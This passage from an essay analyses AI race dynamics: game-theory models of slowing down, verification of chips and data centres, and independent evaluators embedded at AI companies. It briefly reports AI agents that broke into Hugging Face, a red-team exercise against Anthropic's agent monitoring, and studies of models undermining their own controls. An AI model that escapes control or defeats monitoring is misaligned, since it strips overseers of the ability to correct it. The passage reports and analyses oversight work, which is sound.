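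About 80% of the announcements were true. Players made the same choice 69% of the time when one of them had made an announcement, 63% when both had, and 52% when neither had. The gap between one announcement and two was small, and the evidence for it is fairly weak, but the reason for it is clear enough. When only one player made an announcement, that player gave way if they would lose little and got their way if they would lose a lot. When both announced the same value, they couldn't tell from the announcements who should give way.

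Rival developers need both to reassure each other that they would slow and to settle the terms, such as how long to wait between models or which risks to test for. Reassurance favours promises from all of them, but one proposal that the others accept may settle the terms better than several competing ones. The executives who endorsed Amodei's September plan left those terms open.

### Committing a little at a time

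A promise is more credible when breaking it has consequences for whoever made it. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before they exchanged messages in a coordination game. Coordination rose by nearly 50%, senders were more truthful, and receivers trusted them more. The oath carried no legal penalty, so it presumably worked through conscience or reputation. A company's board might feel less bound by such an oath than a student would.

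In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) went further and let players of a minimum game gradually commit to what they said as they talked. In theory, this leaves only one equilibrium, in which everyone makes the highest effort. In the experiment, it significantly raised earnings and worked better than several kinds of talk without commitment.

The worked example suggests that gradual commitment could reduce how much developers need to trust each other. At q = 0.6, a developer needs a one-in-three chance that its rival will slow. Suppose instead that the slowdown comes in ten equal steps, with losses and gains spread evenly over them, and that each developer sees whether the other has taken one step before taking the next. Suppose also that a rival willing to take the first step will take them all. A developer then risks only 2 on the first step,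 instead of 20 on the whole slowdown, to find out whether its rival will join a slowdown worth 40. The required chance falls from 33% to about 5%.

A rival could match the early steps and then race ahead at the end. It has no reason to do this if it also puts q at 0.6, because it would lose by racing, but it does have a reason if it privately puts q at 0.1. Its good behaviour in the early steps is therefore weak evidence of what it will do at the end. The plan also requires each developer to be able to see the other's steps quickly.

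In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2012), almost all groups reached the best outcome when every player could watch everyone else's choices in real time. Monitoring did not help when players sat in a notional circle and could watch only their immediate neighbours. By analogy, American companies that could watch one another but not their Chinese rivals might benefit less from monitoring than the number of companies they could watch would suggest.

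### If rivals could see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) isolates doubt about rivals by assuming that everyone knows the danger. Two firms advance their technology at a constant speed, and each decides only when to stop permanently. A firm that stops keeps earning money from the technology it has built, but it earns less as its rival pulls ahead. As in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard (the risk of a disaster per unit of time) depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both have stopped. The firms can't predict when a disaster will strike, but they agree about the odds.

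If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from going further, the race always ends by a definite point. At that point, an extra unit of progress is no longer worth the risk even if the rival's technology stands still. A firm can stop there without fear of being the only one, because its rival will see it stop, have no reason to continue and stop too.

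When firms can see each other perfectly, the race is limited, but they still have a motive to compete, so the outcome is more dangerous than it would be with a single firm. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm whose rival never advances would stop after 1.9 units of time, while two competing firms may continue until 3.5.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then let the news that a firm has stopped reach its rival after a random lag. The detection rate is the inverse of the average lag, so a rate of 2 means an average lag of half a unit of time. During the lag, the rival keeps racing, so the firm that has stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the lag is too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

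In their main example, four quantities determine how fast detection must be:

- r, the rate at which firms discount future profits;
- α, the rate at which a firm's profits grow as its own technology advances;
- β, the rate at which its profits shrink as its rival's technology advances;
- λ, the hazard, which is constant and greater than α.

Racing forever can sustain itself when the detection rate is below

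rα / (λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this is 0.05 divided by 0.75, or 1/15, so the critical average lag is 15 units of time.

This requirement is lenient, because at the critical rate a firm that stops first has only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival will learn of it before a disaster. This assumes λ is 1, so that a disaster strikes after one unit of time on average if anyone keeps racing. The firm still breaks even by stopping because a joint stop is worth so much. In multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time, a joint stop is worth 10, racing forever is worth about 1.2, and stopping beside a rival that never learns of it is worth about 0.7.

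A greater danger makes the requirement even easier to meet. If λ doubles to 2, the critical rate falls from 1/15 to 1/35. A developer certain of the danger would then be willing to stop first even if it expected its rival to take a very long time to notice, as long as it was certain the rival would follow.

Below the critical detection rate, the firms may stop together or race forever. Above it, every equilibrium in this example ends the race, though the firms may delay because each would rather stop second. Suppose the detection rate is 10, so that news takes a tenth of a unit of time to arrive on average. Outlasting the rival is then worth about 0.6 to a firm, but each firm loses 7.5 in value per unit of time while both hold out, so it isn't worth holding out for long. Faster detection shortens the delay.

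### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop if it saw the firm stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may never stop, whatever it sees. They call this type of firm "crazy" and the other type "rational", and they measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational. Odds of 0.09 mean about an 8% chance that the rival is rational.

Two rational firms could end the race by stopping together at an agreed time, or one could stop first and hope the other follows. Under either plan, a firm that stops loses about 0.4 if its rival never does. If the rival is rational, the firm's gain depends on the plan and the speed of detection.

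Under an agreement to stop together, each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof protects the firm against a rival that never stops, but it prolongs the danger if the rival has kept its word. Faster detection shortens the wait. If the rival has stopped, a firm that waits for proof loses 5.9 at a detection rate of 0.25, but only 3.1 at a rate of 1. As this loss shrinks, a firm has to trust its rival more before it will stop on the agreed date.

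Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will learn of the stop and follow sooner. If the rival is rational, stopping first gains a firm 1.0 compared with racing forever at a detection rate of 0.25, and 3.5 at a rate of 1. A firm needs less trust in its rival to stop first when this gain is larger.

These two effects create three regions:

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
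- With intermediate trust, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects, and neither will stop first.
- With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

The formulas give these thresholds for the same example:

| Detection rate | Average lag | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | Result when the odds are 0.09 |
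|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.43 | stop together or race forever |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.21 | race forever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | race forever |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.07 | some firms stop first |

At odds of 0.09, faster detection does harm at first. Once the detection rate rises above about 0.43, an agreement to stop together collapses because each firm would rather wait for proof. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the rate reaches about 1.79. If the unit of time were a year, an average detection lag of more than 28 months or less than 7 months would leave some chance of ending the race, while any lag in between would make disaster certain. The numbers are arbitrary, so these lags are no guide to AI, but the example shows that a moderate improvement in monitoring can be worse than none.

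Even in the high-trust region, safety is not guaranteed. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of two rational firms never stopping is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. At a detection rate of 3 and odds of 0.09, that limit is 66%, which is too high to be much use. If the odds rise to 0.5 (a one-in-three chance that the rival is rational), it falls to about 2%. Detection cannot replace trust completely, because in this example stopping first requires odds of at least 0.05, however fast detection is.

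Anthropic's June offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same is in effect a decision to wait for proof. A company that doubts its rivals has good reason to set this condition, but if every company sets it, none will slow down. Better monitoring would help only if it was fast enough to make one company willing to slow down first. A shared start date, or a slowdown in small steps, would reduce the need for any company to risk going first.

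### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that stopping is permanent. A real developer could pause, find that its rival was still racing, and start again. This would reduce the disadvantage of stopping first and might weaken the temptation to wait for proof. But a rival's pause would be weaker evidence, since the rival could start again too. Fudenberg and Koh leave this problem of sustaining restraint over time to future work.

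The firms also receive signals that, although late, prove the rival has stopped. To confirm that an AI developer has stopped, outsiders have to establish that it isn't training a model anywhere, including in places they don't know about. A developer could fake a stop, and an honest one might be unable to prove it had stopped.

The model has only two firms. The limit on the race under instant observation also holds with more firms, since each firm that stops knows the rest will see it. Fudenberg and Koh do not extend their results on slow detection and stubborn rivals to larger groups. With more rivals, it is more likely that at least one will never stop, and the minimum game suggests that larger groups would need much more trust in each member.

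The assumption that the hazard is known departs most from the situation of AI developers. A rival that thought the danger was slight would keep racing after seeing others stop, as a firm of the stubborn kind would. Monitoring its conduct would not change its view of the danger.

### What states could check

The hotline for AI incidents between the United States and China does not let either government inspect the other's data centres. Most proposals for such inspections rely on the physical equipment that frontier AI needs. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes *Plan A*, under which each side would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters of chips.

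Chips are the easiest part to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking them because governments would probably struggle to detect secret data centres. A record of who holds each chip from the factory onwards (a chain of custody) would show when chips had gone missing. It would work best for chips made after the record began.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several overlapping checks on data centres. Security cameras could show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with monitoring equipment. Documents from companies that supply data centres could point to sites a government had not declared, which inspectors could then visit. Inspectors could also examine building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear facilities.

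It is harder to verify what chips are doing than to count them. The same chips can serve customers, train a stronger model or run safety research, so a government could keep every chip in a declared building and still break an agreement. Rules against particular kinds of development therefore need closer checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limits on the networking equipment that connects chips, which would make it harder to combine them for a large training run.

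Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many small clusters, which inspectors are less likely to find than one large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that chain-of-custody records and whistleblower programmes could still work then. Whistleblowers might also reveal new research ideas, which cameras and chip counts would not show. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, so smaller amounts of computing power become worth hiding over time.

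Verification may also get harder as AI improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that a highly capable AI system could not defeat. If so, checks would be least reliable when a secret programme was most dangerous, which is one reason to set up monitoring early. Another is Tan's prediction that a lagging player might rush to deploy if it saw its rival about to succeed.

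### How quickly states would have to detect a breach

These plans are for a system that does not yet exist, so nobody knows how long it would take to catch a breach. *Agreements Have a Clock* instead estimates how much time a government would have to respond. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause. Each can secretly resume development, and each pays for monitoring to deter the other. The agreement can last until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than it gains from the pause.

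The agreement allows both countries to keep adding chips during the pause, and they do. With more chips, the follower could reach the frozen frontier sooner if it cheated. Catching up would take it 12 months at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. As the time available for a response shrinks, the monitoring needed for deterrence becomes more expensive. In the baseline case, it stops being worth the cost about 19 months into the pause, when the time to respond falls below 6.9 months.

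Other assumptions change that date considerably. If both countries carry out matching safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. Doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. These periods are all much shorter than the five-year pause in *Plan A*. The numbers are illustrative, and both countries may still race even when an agreement is possible.

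The more evenly matched the countries are, the less time they have to respond to a breach. A follower that is still six months behind but has as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. In that time, the other government would have to confirm the breach, decide what to do and restart its own programme. Deterring such a follower would also take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

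In this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection is simply helpful, because the countries have already agreed to pause and can resume development if they catch a breach. If that holds in practice, better monitoring would help governments more after they had agreed on a date for a joint pause than while each was waiting for the other to move first.

The model includes only the financial cost of monitoring. Governments may worry more about what inspectors would learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden AI model may also learn how to attack the site or copy its methods.

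Even perfect inspections would show only what a country is doing now. A government could obey every rule while it stockpiled chips and prepared to restart development, and its rivals would have to guess at its intentions. Those intentions would matter less if the agreement also limited the number of new chips, because a country that broke it would take longer to catch up. Chips are also the part of AI development that inspectors can check most easily.

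## Which kind of transparency would do more?

Evidence about the danger helps a developer most if it already expects its rival to cooperate, and evidence about the rival helps most if the developer already believes in the danger. The worked example from the start can be used to quantify both effects.

### What one developer would gain from knowing

In that example, each developer loses 100 if acceleration is dangerous and either one races. A developer gains 15 by racing past a rival that has slowed, loses 5 if both slow, and loses 20 by slowing alone. With these numbers, slowing beats racing by 100qt − 20, so a developer should slow when qt is above 0.20.

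Information has value only if it might change that choice. Its value is how much it improves the payoff, averaged over everything the developer might learn. Suppose for now that the rival hears nothing and behaves as it would have anyway.

A developer with q = 0.3 and t = 0.5 races, because 0.3 × 0.5 is only 0.15, and it expects a payoff of −22.5. If it could learn the truth about the danger, there would be two possibilities:

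- With probability 0.3, the danger is real. Racing would yield −92.5 and slowing −62.5, so the developer slows and is better off by 30.
- With probability 0.7, there is no danger. The developer races as before and gains nothing from the news.

Learning whether the danger is real is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9. Learning the rival's choice in advance is worth less. Half the time the rival slows, and the developer gets −5 instead of −15 by slowing too. The other half the rival races and the developer races as it would have anyway, so the average gain is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Learning both facts is worth 12, because there is a 15% chance that the danger is real and the rival slows, and in that case slowing is better than racing by 80.

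The same steps give these values for developers with other beliefs:

| Developer | q | t | Value of the truth about the danger | Value of the rival's choice | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Convinced but distrustful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Trusting but unconvinced | 0.05 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Doubtful of both | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

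The distrustful developer gains nothing from proof of danger because its trust is below 0.20. If the unconvinced developer receives an assurance about the rival, it learns only that it can get ahead. The doubtful developer gains nothing from either the proof or the assurance alone, so a policy that supplied only one would seem useless.

With these numbers, information about the danger is worth more whenever t is greater than q. If the costs differ, it is worth more when the odds that the rival slows, multiplied by g + d, are greater than the odds of danger multiplied by c. A developer that strongly fears falling behind therefore has more use for information about its rival. If slowing alone cost 100 instead of 20, a developer unsure about both the danger and its rival would gain nothing from proof of danger, but knowing the rival's choice would still be worth 5.

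American company leaders who call for a slower pace say they are convinced of the danger but distrust their rivals. The White House doubts the danger and may also doubt its rivals, since it has little reason to expect Chinese restraint.

### When the rival sees the evidence too

Published evidence can also change what the rival does. Suppose that confirming the danger raises t from 0.5 to 0.9, and disproving it lowers t to zero. If the danger is confirmed, the developer that was unsure about both the danger and its rival will slow down, with an expected payoff of −16.5. If it is disproved, both developers race safely and get zero. The average is 0.3 × −16.5 = −4.95, compared with −22.5 without the news, so the news is worth 17.55, nearly twice as much as learning the same thing privately.

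The rival's greater readiness to slow accounts for 13.8 of this. But the developer also loses 5.25, because a rival that knows there is no danger will not slow down needlessly and let the developer get ahead. If confirmation raised t to a value below about 0.65, the developer would do better to keep the evidence to itself.

The difference is much larger for the convinced but distrustful developer. Private proof is worth nothing to it, but public proof that raised t from 0.1 to 0.9 would be worth about 74. The value of publishing depends heavily on why the rival is unlikely to slow. Public proof can persuade a rival that doubts the danger, but if the rival already accepts the danger and would still rather win, publishing would be worth nothing to the developer.

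### If nobody can find the threshold in time

These values apply to evidence that settles whether the danger is real. Developers are more likely to get evidence that progress is self-accelerating, which leaves open how dangerous that is. Suppose q = 0.3 combines a 50% chance that progress is self-accelerating with a 60% chance that self-accelerating progress would be dangerous. Learning only whether progress is self-accelerating either raises q to 0.6 or lowers it to zero. With t at 0.5, this information is worth 5, compared with 9 for evidence that settles whether the danger is real, and is worth no more than learning the rival's choice.

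Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments showed that too much uncertainty about the threshold where danger starts can make cooperation fail, even among players who are sure of the danger and of each other.

Rivals in that position could agree on a limit that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary and might be too loose. But someone with access could check whether a rival had kept to it, so transparency about rivals would become the more useful kind, provided a breach carried a penalty.

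### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can gather both kinds of information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give independent evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. It recommends starting with three questions: whether the company's monitoring catches misbehaviour by its own AI agents, whether those agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models remain aligned throughout training and use.

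The answers would be evidence about the danger. The same access could also show whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, which Charnock and colleagues mention as a possible later use. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

The first attempts were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

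Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded the practice that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside the six METR staff who began working at Anthropic in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and office space, but that Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

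OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from the organisation will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

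Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several researchers thought the programme fell well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

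OpenAI's programme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it will reveal little about how fast the company is moving. Anthropic has let METR study its research speed, but it considers computing and training information, which rivals would most want to check, too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator could partly avoid this conflict by confirming that a company had kept to a limit without publishing the company's scores. Withholding the scores would also keep rivals from learning that the contest was close, since that knowledge might make them less careful.

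METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is a natural candidate to check a joint limit. But reports would have to arrive quickly. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a 60-day wait could begin and end between two reports. Faster notice would help companies that had already agreed to wait, but moderately faster notice can also tempt each company to hold out for proof that the other has stopped.

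Supporters of embedded evaluators often point to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. On-site inspection is also common in nuclear power and meat production. But bank supervisors represent a government that can demand documents and impose penalties, whereas AI evaluators depend on a company's consent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, lists full editorial control, several evaluators per company and no payment that depends on the findings. An Illinois law, SB 315, is a little closer to the banking model because it requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

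### Incident reports between states

No evaluator has comparable access to both American and Chinese developers. The closest substitute the two governments have is the hotline for AI incidents, which could also convey information about both the danger and the rival. If one government reported that AI agents had escaped a developer's control, the other would learn about a danger its own companies might not have encountered yet. It would also learn that its rival had seen the danger, and each government would know that the other was aware of it.

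Such a report might be more believable than a general statement of concern, because admitting a failure is embarrassing and can expose a weakness. But a government that wanted its rival to slow could exaggerate an incident. Silence would be even harder to interpret, since a government that reported nothing might have had no incident, missed one or hidden one. Reports would be more believable if the other side could send investigators, like those from METR and Redwood Research who went to OpenAI.

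Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and they don't show how fast a country's developers are advancing. So they are more useful for establishing that there is a danger than for checking whether a rival has slowed.

### Promises to slow if others do

A developer can reduce its dependence on trust by promising to slow only if its rival does. In the worked example, suppose the two developers could sign an agreement that bound them only once both had signed, so that either could still race if the other refused. Such an agreement is better than a joint race whenever q is above 0.05, however little the two trust each other. For the developer that is unsure about both the danger and its rival, a signed agreement would be worth 17.5, almost exactly as much as public evidence about the danger.

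This depends on the agreement being binding. Anthropic has offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same, but nobody can enforce that offer. For countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* adds that each side's threat to restart must be credible, and that a longer agreement could include a scheduled restart date or a detection standard that tightens over time.

A developer could also commit to slowing first, without conditions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that this can help. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm credibly commits to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all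 of them can end up better off. The paper's abstract makes the more cautious claim that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

The model also explains why firms might want such commitments. When there are enough competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as in Tan's suicide region.

In the worked example, a developer that can credibly slow first does not need to know whether its rival trusts it. Once the rival sees the developer slow, it should follow if its own estimate of the danger is above 0.20. With q = 0.6, the developer would gain from moving first if it thought there was at least a 27% chance that the rival's estimate was that high.

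Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about acting alone. Gan models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. When all three race, each spends half its computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three at the same level would achieve.

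In Gan's model, when one of three companies slows a little, the others also slow if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less than that. This may be one reason commitments help only in some environments.

Amodei also argues that rivals might follow because they compete for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The case of embedded evaluators partly fits this account, since OpenAI let them in after Anthropic did, though with narrower access. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a slowdown.

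### Can information help if the payoffs stay the same?

Some researchers think neither kind of transparency would be enough. The companies in Gan's model already know how dangerous the race is and can work out what their rivals will do, and they race anyway. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the rule that would be best for the three companies together, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

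Each company resists delay because it counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates, and because delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize. A company acting alone delays another month only if doing so lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, while under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that companies spend half their computing power on research and then works out how strong competition must be to explain that share, so the model cannot show that competition is really that strong. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

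Gan uses the model to criticise the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no limit on speed. In the model, if all companies raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would also race faster, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Turning the accord into law would not change this unless the law also limited speed.

One remedy in the model is much more radical transparency. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule voluntarily. But if companies published late or kept some research private, part of the race would return. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which would read the findings too.

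A penalty for racing changes the payoffs more directly. In the worked example, slowing is better when 100qt plus the penalty is above 20. The developer that is unsure of both would slow at a penalty of 5, the distrustful one at 11, the unconvinced one at 15.5 and the doubtful one at about 18. A penalty of 18 would therefore make all four slow without giving any of them new information.

Liability for harm is one such penalty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which sets out the suicide region discussed earlier, argues that liability can reduce the risk of human extinction, even though nobody could collect damages afterwards, because smaller disasters would come from the same failures of alignment. A company that cannot tell in advance which would follow has to take liability for the smaller disasters seriously, and so has a reason to guard against the failures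 that could cause either. The argument is weaker for a company that could not pay for even a smaller disaster, or that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race.

Sharing the gains makes winning less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a promise by developers to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits, in a model where firms cut safety to win. Sharing with the losers would also reduce the loss from falling behind. Suppose it removed the gain of 15 from racing alone and halved the loss from slowing alone to 10. The required trust at q = 0.3 would fall from 0.67 to 0.29, and the developer unsure about both the danger and its rivals would slow down.

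Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, has long argued for trade restrictions, using the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as his main example. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to stop trading them with countries that stayed out. Once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing markets and suppliers. Barrett argues that this turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

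The worked example can reproduce this. At q = 0.1, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a developer loses 15 in trade by racing while its rival keeps to the treaty, racing alone yields −10 instead of 5, which is worse than the −5 from slowing together. But the required trust is still 0.8, because a developer that slows alone gets no protection. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by taking effect only once enough large users of the chemicals had ratified it, so no country had to go first.

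Advanced chips are the obvious goods to restrict in an AI treaty. The United States already limits their export to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so while it seeks cooperation on safety. Under Barrett's scheme, by contrast, a country could regain access by joining. The US limits give China no reason to slow if it expects to lose access to the chips either way.

Those who favour more transparency can reply that all these measures require some agreement about the danger. In the worked example, a government that puts q below 0.05 prefers a joint race to a joint delay, so it has no reason to adopt a penalty or sign a treaty. But 0.05 is well below the 0.20 a developer needs before trust alone can make it slow down, so evidence too weak to stop a race could still justify a law. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, for example, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the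 hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

The effect of a penalty also depends on how often breaches are caught. If inspectors detect half of them, the penalty of 18 has to rise to 36 to have the same effect. Governments could monitor compliance with the ozone treaty fairly easily because few companies made the chemicals, but AI research is easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys ways to enforce an AI agreement, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and what would follow a violation. It also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before technical limits do.
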